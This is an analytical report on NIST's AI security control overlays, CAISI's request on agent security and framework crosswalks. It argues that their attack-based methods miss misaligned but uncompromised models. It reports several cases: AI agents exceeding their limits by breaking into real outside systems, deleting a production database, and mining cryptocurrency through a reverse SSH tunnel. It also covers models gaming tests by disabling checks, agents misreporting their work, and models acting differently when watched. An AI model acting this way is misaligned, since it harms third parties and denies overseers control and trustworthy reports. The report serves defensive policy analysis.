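NIST is behind schedule on the overlays. It first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it promised drafts of 8605 and 8605A by the third quarter, which ended on June 30, 2026. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists nothing newer than the outline as of its October update. NIST planned to release the other volumes through 2026 and 2027 and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The agent volume comes last, so there is no agent overlay to assess yet, only the method NIST intends to use for it.

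The overlays are voluntary, but regulators may come to expect organisations to use them. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that NIST's security publications have become regulatory expectations before. For instance, FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires contractors to implement SP 800-53.

### Starting from a list of attacks

In 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev presented a four-step method in which a team chooses a use case, assesses its cybersecurity risks, selects and tailors controls, and compares them with the controls the organisation already has. The risk assessment could in principle start from any risk, but the risks they listed for generative AI were attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection, along with "Misaligned Objects", apparently a mistake for the "Misaligned Outputs" in NIST's attack taxonomy.

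By January 2026, NIST had made the taxonomy the explicit starting point. The team now maps each attack to the controls that would counter it, identifies which are already in the moderate baseline, and tailors controls to the use case. NIST tailors controls even if they are in the baseline, as five of the eleven examples are. This makes sense because, as Pillitteri and Vassilev note, organisations don't apply every control to every component. For example, a company may restrict access to its payroll records but leave its training data open to the whole engineering department.

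The taxonomy is NIST's AI 100-2e2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It numbers each attack and groups the attacks mainly by what the attacker violates, such as availability, integrity or privacy. For example, NISTAML.011 is model poisoning, and NISTAML.022 is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it, such as changing a stop sign so that a car's vision system takes it for a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* acknowledges that AI systems also have flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but places those flaws out of scope.

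Model poisoning shows how the method works and what it misses. Pillitteri and Vassilev describe it as the intentional corruption of a model to make it behave incorrectly, add bias, hide a backdoor or degrade its performance. They suggest eleven controls, including least privilege, system monitoring and integrity checks. A developer's badly chosen reward could give a model the same bias without any poisoning. An integrity check, which compares the model file with the approved version, would not detect this because the approved version already had the bias. Monitoring might reveal the bias, but only if someone measured for it.

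A taxonomy of attacks can reasonably leave out inaccuracy, but the omission is harder to defend when the taxonomy is used to select controls from SP 800-53, which NIST wrote to address human errors and structural failures as well as attacks. NIST's best defence is that it assumes every organisation already manages its other risks, and that organisations can use the overlays alongside its AI Risk Management Framework, a broader voluntary guide. But Pillitteri and Vassilev justify the overlays partly on the ground that existing guidelines are often very high-level and organisations need guidance they can assess consistently. Leaving misalignment to the broader framework would leave organisations without that kind of guidance for it.

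### An attack number for every control

NIST proposes the same template for each control in an overlay, with fields for the control's name, whether it is in the moderate baseline, the stages of the AI life cycle it applies to, any assumptions, and the tailoring. The last field is "Relevant NIST AI 100-2e2025 Attack ID", and all eleven examples have at least one number in it.

The attack number fits some controls well. SC-7(10), which aims to stop data from leaving a system, cites the taxonomy's privacy attacks. CM-4 cites NISTAML.022, evasion, which is a stranger choice because the control covers changes that the organisation makes itself, with no attacker involved. It requires the organisation to analyse the effects of a change before making it, and NIST's new discussion warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour and introduce bias, drift or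 inaccuracy.

SC-5(3), on detecting denial of service, has a similar problem. NIST says a key objective is to prevent a "self-inflicted DoS", in which a model's uncontrolled retraining overloads the system. But the number beside it is NISTAML.031, which stands for model extraction, where an attacker copies a model by studying its answers.

These could be mistakes in an early draft that NIST calls incomplete. But they would be hard to correct, because the taxonomy has no number for a model that overloads its own system or drifts after an engineer changes a setting.

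An overlay can therefore include behaviour that isn't an attack if an author thinks of it, but the label will be misleading. NIST plans to release the finished overlays as data in an online tool, where a security team could sort the controls by attack. A team whose model only processes internal sensor data might decide that evasion is unlikely and give CM-4 a low priority. It would then miss the warning about drift, which doesn't depend on outsiders.

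The template would need only a small change to let its last field include a cause other than an attack. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, already defines a type of incident that could go in that field, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take.

### Least privilege for a maintenance model

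Of the SP 800-53 controls, NIST has adapted AC-6, least privilege, most directly to models and agents. The original requirement covers users and the programs acting for them. NIST keeps this requirement, applies it throughout the AI life cycle, and adds a new discussion.

The new text begins with protecting the model from people, and its stated purpose is to ensure that only "authorized and appropriate individuals" can use the model. It then extends least privilege to services, models, data pipelines and AI agents. NIST suggests separate identities for the pipeline that trains the model, the service that runs it and the agents that monitor it, with each service account limited to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects permissions to change over the life cycle.

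One of NIST's two use cases for predictive AI is maintenance. A model reads sensor data, predicts which equipment will fail and automatically creates work orders, and the organisation later updates the model according to the maintenance that was actually needed. A water company with several hundred pumps could apply AC-6 like this:

- The training pipeline can read old sensor data and repair records and save a new model file. It loses this access when training ends.
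- The service that runs the model can read live sensor data and create work orders. It can't change the model file or the repair records.
- The monitoring program can read the predictions and the repair records, but can't change anything.

NIST links AC-6 to model poisoning and data poisoning, and these limits would help against both. An intruder who took over the running service couldn't corrupt the repair records the company will use for retraining. The limits also have a benefit that NIST doesn't mention. If the company later replaced the predictive model with an agent, the agent couldn't edit the records that determine its score. Editing those records would be one of the simplest ways to game its objective.

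AC-6 helps much less if the company has chosen the wrong objective. For example, the company might penalise the model heavily for each pump failure it misses and hardly at all for an unnecessary repair, so the model learns to flag almost every pump. The service has permission to create work orders, so it creates hundreds, and crews replace parts that had years of use left. The pumps then stop failing, and the model looks excellent on paper because nobody can easily tell which of the discarded parts would have broken. Every account has kept to its permissions. A daily cap on work orders would reduce the waste, but AC-6 covers what an account may do, not whether it does too much of it.

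### Four controls that could restrain a misbehaving model

NIST lists another 48 controls that it may add to the predictive overlay, but it has not yet given any guidance on applying them to AI. Four of them look as though they could restrain a misbehaving model, but the only basis for judging them so far is their general requirements in SP 800-53.

SI-10(3), "Predictable Behavior", has the least promising requirement of these controls, despite its name. The organisation has to verify that a system behaves in a predictable and documented way when it receives invalid inputs, such as letters in a date field. But the mail assistant that sent a client the owner's notes on price was answering a valid email. To cover that case, NIST would have to extend the requirement to valid inputs and change what it means by predictable, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

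A maximum failure rate would be more realistic. The firm could document that the assistant may send out internal notes in at most 1% of relevant requests, and then test the assistant against that limit. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing all 300 tests would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%, provided that the test requests resemble real ones and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because a firm with a thousand such requests a week would leak its notes about ten times a week.

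SI-15, on output filtering, requires an organisation to check that the output of programs it selects is consistent with the expected content. The typical example in SP 800-53 is a database attack that makes a program return information it should never display. The maintenance model's output would pass this check because it contains what the company expects, a pump number and a probability. The mail assistant's output is harder to check because almost anything a polite employee might write counts as expected.

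New wording for SI-15 could state that output includes actions, such as sending a file or creating a work order, and that the organisation should set limits on each series of outputs as well as each single output. The water company could then hold back any batch that contains ten times the usual number of work orders. This would catch the model that flags every pump, but not the assistant that attaches one extra contract.

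Under SI-17, on fail-safe procedures, the organisation lists possible failures and a response to each, such as alerting an operator or shutting down a process. SP 800-53 gives examples such as a lost connection between components. The agent that deletes backups to cut costs hasn't failed in that sense, because all its components are working. The organisation would have to list certain behaviours as failures too, such as trying to delete the latest backup or writing a report that contradicts the log, and software outside the agent would have to detect them.

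Guidance for agents would also have to define a safe stop. A company can switch off the maintenance model and go back to inspecting pumps on a schedule, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database might leave two incomplete copies. The guidance would therefore need to cover interruption as well as detection, perhaps by recommending that the organisation keep the original database until the agent has finished and someone has checked the new one.

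CA-7, continuous monitoring, would need the least rewriting. It requires the organisation to choose what to measure and how often, keep assessing its controls, and respond to what it finds. The organisation can choose to measure the model's behaviour. For example, the firm could send the mail assistant fifty test requests every month, each with internal notes in the requested file, and count how often the assistant discloses the notes. NIST could recommend such a test in the control's discussion section without changing the requirement.

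NIST's existing guidance on monitoring, however, focuses on attacks. For SI-4(2), on real-time analysis, it describes tools that identify attempts to subvert the model and spot unusual responses, which might mean that an attacker is extracting information. If NIST writes the discussion of CA-7 in the same way, organisations will probably measure attacks.

### A mapping for agents from outside NIST

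*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) already maps 20 SP 800-53 controls to agents in federal systems where one agent hands part of a task to another. Least privilege, for example, means giving an agent only the authority it needs for its part of the task, and continuous monitoring means checking the agents while they run.

Patil also uses audit review and system monitoring to look for "intent drift", in which subtasks move away from the user's original request, and treats this as a sign of an insider threat. The insider threat label fits an uncompromised model better than any of NIST's numbered attacks, because an insider starts with legitimate access. (The paper numbers the control PM-25, but the insider threat programme in SP 800-53 is PM-12.) The mapping omits SI-10, SI-15 and SI-17. The omission of SI-15, which covers output filtering, is surprising because Patil's system filters outputs.

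That system relies on a separate service, not a language model, to approve every handover. An agent can't pass on more authority than it has. In one example, an agent handling a disability claim has permission to read records. When it tries to send data to an outside address, a proxy blocks the call because it isn't on the agent's list. The agent then runs a permitted query but produces a demographic profile, which the output filter rejects as the wrong type of result.

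Patil tested the system on 150 attacks and 366 harmless scenarios. Blocking unlisted calls stopped 86.7% of the attacks, and adding the output filter stopped the rest. The system blocked none of the harmless scenarios. Each attack assumes one of seven kinds of adversary, such as an outsider who injects instructions or a compromised agent. But neither the call list nor the output filter depends on why an agent acts, so both should work equally well on a misaligned agent that makes the same calls.

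The check for intent drift is much weaker. It compares the user's goal with the delegating agent's description of the subtask, and on its own it caught only 13% of attacks with carefully reworded descriptions. A misaligned agent might not need to reword anything. The mail assistant could truthfully describe its subtask as answering a client's request for a contract. The call would be on its list and the output of a permitted type, and Patil acknowledges that the output filter can't catch manipulation within a permitted type.

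The paper also claims full coverage of nine of the ten risks on OWASP's agentic list, including the tenth, which it calls "Insufficient Logging". OWASP's tenth entry is Rogue Agents, so the claim doesn't show that the system covers that risk.

### What the method implies for the agent volume

If NIST keeps its method, the agent volume will start from a list of attacks on agents. That list is improving. The 2025 taxonomy has at most a page on agent security. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The draft is open for comment until December 18. More precise descriptions of attacks will probably lead to more suitable controls.

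Many of those controls, such as limits on deleting data, would also restrain an uncompromised agent. The method is less likely to produce safeguards that are no use against attackers, such as a test of how often an agent claims to have read files it never opened. No attack leads to that test, so someone would have to propose it separately.

NIST asks for comments on gaps and is open to controls that SP 800-53 doesn't yet contain. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) lists an overlay or similar profile for agents among the most repeated requests in the responses to NIST's January 2026 request for information. Respondents also asked for fixed policy rules, narrowly limited credentials and monitoring with a way to undo actions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement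 that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting.

The volume for developers could matter even more for misalignment, because developers can change a model's training and most users can't. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* names two documents as its main sources. One covers secure software development and how to protect the important parts of a model, and the other covers the risk that people will misuse powerful models. Accidentally rewarding the wrong behaviour in training falls outside the main topics of both documents, so NIST would need to go beyond those topics to give developers guidance on it.

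### Choosing controls and applying them

NIST chooses controls for its AI overlays by starting from attacks, but most of the controls it chooses also work against accidents and misaligned models. Access limits, boundary protection and system logs run outside the model, so they still work if the model does not cooperate. Output filtering would be as dependable if ordinary software did the checking, but less dependable if NIST let organisations use a second language model trained similarly to the first.

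The January outline covers causes inside the model slightly better than its method suggests. Besides poisoning, it mentions configuration changes that alter a model's behaviour and retraining that gets out of control. It doesn't mention a badly chosen reward or objective, which was the problem with both the maintenance model and the mail assistant.

NIST doesn't explicitly call for behavioural evaluation, but two of the eleven examples come close. CM-4 includes an analysis of how a change affects the model's behaviour, although a comparison with the previous version can't reveal a fault that both versions share. SA-15(1), on quality metrics, is more useful because NIST's new discussion says that organisations are not expected to deploy a model until it meets metrics they have defined. NIST says these metrics "can include" benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack, which leaves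 room for other measures. The water company could therefore add a limit on unnecessary repairs and test the model on old sensor data from pumps whose later history it knows. A model that flagged nearly every pump would fail that test before deployment.

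## Where NIST names misaligned behaviour as a security risk

NIST's attack taxonomy has no number for a model with the wrong aims. Yet in January 2026, the month of the overlay outline, another part of NIST put such models on a short list of security risks. This was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models and went by the name AI Safety Institute until 2025. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and it named three risks that come from the model inside an agent:

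- attacks through data, such as prompt injection or poisoned training material
- models with backdoors that somebody planted on purpose
- uncompromised models whose behaviour may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example through specification gaming or misaligned objectives

NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, published four days later, moves poisoned models into a group of "insecure models" but keeps uncompromised models as a separate risk. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the request is part of the Trump administration's effort to shift NIST from evaluating existential risks to security practices and measurement. The request still covers misaligned objectives, perhaps because CAISI now presents them as a security problem.

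Only the background section of NIST's request covers harm without an attacker and names causes inside the model. None of the questions that follow mentions misalignment, and NIST's example of a safeguard in the model itself is resistance to prompt injection. NIST also limited the request to agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots unless they bear directly on the security of agents. The request therefore doesn't cover a model that only summarises contracts, even if it has learned to leave out awkward clauses.

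### Defining misalignment by its effects

NIST identifies the risk by what the model's behaviour could do to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and doesn't define a misaligned objective. When the mail assistant sends a client the owner's notes on price, the security team can record a loss of confidentiality without first establishing what the assistant was trying to do. The team can also rate the damage on its usual scale, use controls it already has, and count such leaks in a test.

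CAISI has seen specification gaming in its own tests. It searched old evaluation logs with a tool built on a language model, and NIST reports that some models had found online walkthroughs for hacking exercises. Others crashed a server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the flaw the exercise was about. On coding tests, models switched off checks or added code whose only use was to pass the test. People confirmed each case of successful cheating. NIST cautions that the logs are a poor basis for comparing benchmarks because they came from tests run for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts.

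Crashing a server harms availability, but looking up the answer harms none of the three properties unless a misleading test score counts as a loss of integrity. Although the same tendency could easily cause both, NIST's definition clearly covers only the crash.

The definition also leaves out some expensive failures. The water company's maintenance model flags nearly every pump because its developer penalised missed failures so heavily. This wastes parts and labour but doesn't damage any information. An agent that talks customers into contracts they don't need may still record every sale accurately. The assistant that read twelve contracts and reported on forty is a borderline case, because integrity protects records against improper changes, and the assistant changed no existing records but added a false one.

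### Unreliable without being misaligned

NIST's wording covers the behaviour of uncompromised models in general, with misalignment only as an example. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) uses this breadth to argue that an agent need not be misaligned to threaten security, because it can behave differently each time it gets the same task.

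They base this on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs (a benchmark is a standard set of test tasks). The researchers gave each task five times and scored the agents on twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result in the same way each time
- robustness to faults, changed data formats and reworded requests
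- predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how often it breaks set limits and how much harm that does

Agents frequently produced different outcomes on identical runs. They often handled a failed connection but went wrong when somebody reworded a request without changing its meaning. Most couldn't distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, and on open-ended tasks this ability had not improved in 18 months. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. Larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones, which the researchers attributed to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Safety improved, and agents' stated confidence matched their results more closely. The study doesn't cover models from 2026, but its findings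 undermine the assumption that more capable models are automatically more dependable.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose each succeeds on 90% of runs. One always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, so a firm can give those tasks to a person. The other has a 10% chance of failing each time it attempts any task. If it ran each task five times, it would succeed on some runs and fail on others for about 41% of its tasks (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵), and the firm couldn't predict which runs would fail.

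The Princeton researchers illustrate the security risk with a hypothetical airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. A customer who isn't entitled to the refund can just ask again. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the chance of at least one approval in three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The customer needs no hacking skills, so the researchers have a good case for treating inconsistency as a weakness in access control.

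But a test for inconsistency can miss misalignment. A mail assistant that attached the owner's notes to every reply would score perfectly on consistency. The safety metrics could expose it if someone had listed the notes among the things it must not send.

The Princeton researchers say that SP 800-53 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework address adversarial security but don't fully cover unreliable agents. This slightly understates the scope of SP 800-53, which also lists human errors and structural failures among its threats. Their suggestion to borrow from other kinds of engineering is more useful. For instance, the car industry's SOTIF standard deals with systems that are unsafe even though every component works as designed. The mail assistant's case is similar, since its tools, login and model all worked.

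### When an authorised agent does harm

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, was more concerned with agents that work well, stay within their permissions and still do harm. In one of its examples, an agent with no email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another, an agent that is not allowed to open the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. Both agents are pursuing the user's goal in a way the user never meant to allow.

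Anthropic argues that NIST's documents have no category for this. SP 800-61, NIST's incident response guide, defines an incident partly as something that happens "without lawful authority", and all seven of its examples begin with an attacker. But the user gave the agent access to the calendar, so the agent arguably had authority to edit it. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of more than 80 responses, reports that Microsoft raised the same problem with the definition. The incident guidance that NIST later wrote with NSA and CISA partly meets this objection, because it includes significant actions that nobody told an agent to take. However, that guidance is about training AI systems.

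Anthropic also argues that the three security properties fit such cases badly, since the agent that inferred the salaries read only documents it was allowed to read. This argument is less convincing, because database specialists have long treated the ability to deduce a secret from several permitted facts as a confidentiality problem. But Anthropic is right that an access log would show nothing wrong, because the agent opened each document properly and inferred the salaries by combining them.

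Mallah (2026) assumes a more difficult opponent in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation concerned with large-scale AI risks. Mallah compares a misaligned agent to an insider with legitimate access who gradually collects data, passwords and influence through steps that are each allowed. The skills that let an agent find its way around a company would also help it understand how the company monitors it, so it might behave well during a test and badly afterwards. Mallah wants testers to watch agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions, and to treat a steady build-up of access as a warning even if no single action has set off an alarm.

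Anthropic and Mallah agree that fixed limits outside the model should contain the damage, but they differ in how much they expect from the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants. According to Anthropic's own research, Claude does this in 16.4% of turns on very hard tasks, more than double the rate on easy ones. This should help when an instruction is ambiguous, but it would help much less with the mail assistant, which wasn't unsure and had learned that asking keeps a request open. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always stop at the right moments and that no single mechanism should be relied on alone.

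Other respondents asked for better ways to find or contain such agents. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, calls in its *NIST RFI* (2026) for a better science of misalignment evaluations, including methods for models that recognise when they are being tested. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) focuses on overseeing agents with valid credentials while they run. One of its ideas is a risk budget, which limits the total exposure an agent can build up during a long task. A budget that carried over from one night to the next could stop an agent that deletes a few backups every night, a pattern that a monitor looking for sudden changes would miss.

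These were not the main concerns of most respondents. Wallsten and Oh Lam found a consensus that the greatest threat is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material the agent reads. The most common advice was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of building a new one. That is sensible but limited, because those frameworks start from attacks and extending them will not change that.

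### What NIST has published since

In May 2026 Riggs and colleagues published NIST's summary of the responses. It reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worries about them are holding back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

NIST's new AI Agent Standards Initiative works partly on agent identity. A NIST concept paper from February 2026, which *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites, covers how organisations identify agents and decide what those agents may do. Better identification would make it easier to establish which agent deleted a backup and on whose behalf, but it wouldn't reveal whether the agent had a bad objective.

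A March 2026 NIST report on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI systems is more relevant to misaligned behaviour, because monitoring can detect harmful behaviour whatever its cause. But the report discusses challenges and is not itself a control that an auditor can check.

### Three NIST documents and one misaligned agent

NIST had divided AI risks among several documents before CAISI issued its request, and each document treats a misaligned agent differently.

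The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate properties of trustworthy AI. Roughly, a safe system doesn't endanger people, property or the environment, and a secure one protects confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. The agent that deleted backups to cut costs was unsafe if the backups count as property, and it also made data unavailable. The mail assistant's behaviour is harder to classify because nobody gained unauthorised access to the notes. It probably belongs under a third property, "valid and reliable", which concerns whether a system does what its intended use requires.

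The same badly chosen reward could therefore cause a safety, security or quality problem, depending on what the agent damaged. In a large company, these may go to three different teams. The framework does call for behavioural evaluation in general terms, since it calls for testing AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, but organisations must decide which behaviours to test.

The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) applies that framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. One of the twelve risks it lists is confabulation, which means confidently stating something false. The false report about forty contracts would fit there. But the profile attributes confabulation mainly to how models predict likely text, which doesn't explain a model that has learned that complete-looking reports earn higher rewards.

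Anthropic points out that NIST's April 2024 draft of AI 600-1 included misaligned or badly specified goals, and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, under a risk called human-AI configuration. In the final version, from July 2024, that risk covers only how people relate to AI, for example by trusting it too much or becoming emotionally attached to it. So NIST removed misaligned goals from its list of generative AI risks about eighteen months before CAISI named them as a security risk for agents.

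The draft Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It focuses on three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. A company's own misaligned agent would normally belong to the first area, as a system to protect. But if the agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to delete backups, its actions look like those in the third, even though the company installed it and nobody is attacking. The profile's advice on limiting access and detecting unusual activity should still help in that case, but its advice on protecting the agent from outsiders would not.

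### What the mappings lose

Few security teams have time to compare all these documents, so many rely on mappings, which are tables that link an entry in one framework to related entries in others. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2026 LLM list maps its ten risks to nine frameworks. Cyber Security News names eight of them:

- OWASP's lists for agentic applications and for data security
- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, its dictionary of software weaknesses
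- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1
- the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group

SP 800-53 is not among the eight, though it could be the ninth. If it isn't, the list links to NIST's descriptions of risk but not to the controls that federal agencies must implement.

OWASP also has a larger mapping, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. An earlier version, which PkgStats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* reproduces, linked 41 vulnerabilities to 20 frameworks. That version didn't include SP 800-53, but it included FedRAMP, the cloud programme that requires SP 800-53 controls, so readers could trace vulnerabilities to those controls indirectly.

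The next table lists the closest equivalents of excessive agency and misinformation, based on each framework's definitions. OWASP may pair some of them differently.

| Framework | Excessive agency | Misinformation | What the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | stealing or destroying data through an agent's tools | discovering a model's hallucinations | harm without an attacker |
| MITRE CWE | missing checks on who may do what | no close match | causes inside the model |
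| AI 600-1 | human-AI configuration, in part | confabulation | excessive permissions; learned misreporting |
| AI Risk Management Framework | safe; secure and resilient | valid and reliable | specific remedies |
| SP 800-53 | least privilege (AC-6) | output filtering (SI-15), in part | harmful but permitted actions; whether a statement is true |

Excessive agency maps fairly well from OWASP to SP 800-53, because least privilege limits an agent regardless of why it acts. It maps less well to ATLAS, which leaves out every malfunction not caused by an adversary. A team that goes from OWASP to ATLAS and then looks for defences against the ATLAS techniques may end up with a filter for hidden instructions. It could then record excessive agency as covered, even though the filter would not stop the assistant that sends out the owner's notes unprompted.

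Mapping Misinformation to confabulation loses more, because confabulation describes models that lack the right answer, and the obvious remedy is to supply better sources. A team that follows this mapping will have little reason to compare the assistant's report on forty contracts with the log of files the assistant opened.

Mappings are still useful for finding controls that an organisation already has, but they are misleading when someone reads a link as proof that two entries cover the same thing. The earlier version of the crosswalk invited users to select the frameworks they follow and "score your coverage in 60 seconds". Such a score can reflect only the links in the table, which has no row for a tendency that none of the source lists describes.

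Rogue Agents, at least on its wider definition, is the OWASP entry closest to the risk from uncompromised models in CAISI's request. NIST could link that risk directly to a control such as continuous monitoring (CA-7), without first finding an attack that leads to the same control.

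## What these frameworks would do about three cases with no attacker

According to ReversingLabs, the leaders of OWASP's LLM list mainly advise protecting the system around the model instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Mend.io sees this as a change in the job, after the industry concentrated on the model for two years.

The advice is about manipulation, but a broader argument follows from it. A model can damage a company's records only through software that the company controls. If that software blocks the deletion of the customer database, the company doesn't have to find out why the model tried to delete it. This helps because it is hard to establish why a model did something, even with a complete record of its actions, while a competent administrator can quickly check whether an account has permission to delete.

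The argument works well for the incident that OWASP's leaders used to introduce rogue agents. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database. Excessive agency describes this well, and AC-6, NIST's control on least privilege, would have prevented it, because an agent can't destroy a database if its account can't delete anything in it. Removing that permission doesn't require knowing why the agent might delete data. A recent backup out of the agent's reach also makes any loss much easier to repair. ATLAS has a technique for destroying data through an agent's tools, but it applies only to adversaries.

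In explaining its precautions for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could do harm without any malicious user. The company wants a very high standard of alignment first, with detection and containment as a second layer of defence.

OWASP's ordering suits companies that can't retrain the models they use. But it assumes that the limits work as intended and that the harm is something the model does. Developers themselves have described three cases that challenge these assumptions more than the Replit incident does.

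### Claude on the open internet

Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems four times during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that one outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds before release.

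Nobody attacked Claude, but it isn't obvious that Claude was misaligned either. Someone had asked it to break into computers and told it that the computers weren't real. At first Anthropic leaned towards this explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin points to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

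In a similar incident in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. The model was undergoing a cyber evaluation run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore probably explains only part of the behaviour.

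A security team could have prevented Claude's break-ins without settling any of this. In OWASP's terms, the agents had excessive agency because they had internet access nobody intended. SP 800-53's boundary protection control (SC-7) has an enhancement that blocks all network traffic except what is specifically allowed. If the partner had applied it correctly, Claude could not have reached any outside system, whatever it believed about its targets. SA-9, on external services, would also have helped, because it requires an organisation to monitor whether its suppliers meet its security requirements.

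But the test's designers already thought they had cut Claude off. The misconfiguration removed that protection without their knowledge, and they kept asking the model to hack whatever it could reach. The argument that causes don't matter is valid only while the limits work. Once a limit fails, the damage depends on what the model is inclined to do without it.

ATLAS would be more useful to the organisations that Claude broke into. From their point of view there was an adversary, and an analyst could label its steps, though MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue might fit better if the target was an ordinary computer system. Neither catalogue gives Anthropic a good way to record that the intruder was its own model, following instructions in what it had described as a simulation.

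Anthropic took about seven months to notice the earliest incident, a break-in in January 2026 that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each run, and disclosed three incidents on July 30. It found the January incident in August, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this found no further incidents as serious. Anthropic had a record of the January break-in during that time, so a company can meet a requirement to keep logs and still leave an incident undetected for months.

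### ROME's unrequested mining

ROME is an open-source agent that writes and runs code. A team connected with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), confirms that ROME used its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

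Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network rule, but the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, the traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started those tool calls and run that code on its own initiative.

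ROME had diverted some of the processors meant for its training to mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside the network that lets an outside machine reach back in. No prompt had asked for mining or tunnels, and the tasks required neither.

The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that the mining was a means to some end, but it is hard to see how mining would help an agent finish a coding exercise. The matching timestamps and logs are good evidence that ROME's actions caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence of why it took those actions. It may have been repeating patterns from its training data without any aim that a person would recognise.

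This case supports ordinary security practice more than the other two do. The first warning came from a firewall, while the team's training curves had shown nothing unusual. The relevant control in SP 800-53 is SI-4, system monitoring. SC-7 also applies, because a rule allowing the training servers to contact only approved addresses would have blocked the tunnel. The rule would probably also have made the mining useless, since miners normally have to send their results to someone, though the agent could still have wasted processor time trying.

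The system that ran ROME's sandboxes could restrict each one's network access, which *Let It Flow* presents as a way to limit the harm from misbehaving agents. ROME still acted outside the intended sandbox, so this was another case in which a limit in the design didn't hold in practice.

The closest entries on OWASP's lists are excessive agency and rogue agents, and unbounded consumption covers some of the wasted computing power. An analyst could describe the mining and the tunnel with existing ATT&CK techniques, but the labels would imply an intruder, a theory the team had to abandon. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance on AI training fits best because it covers incidents with no intruder.

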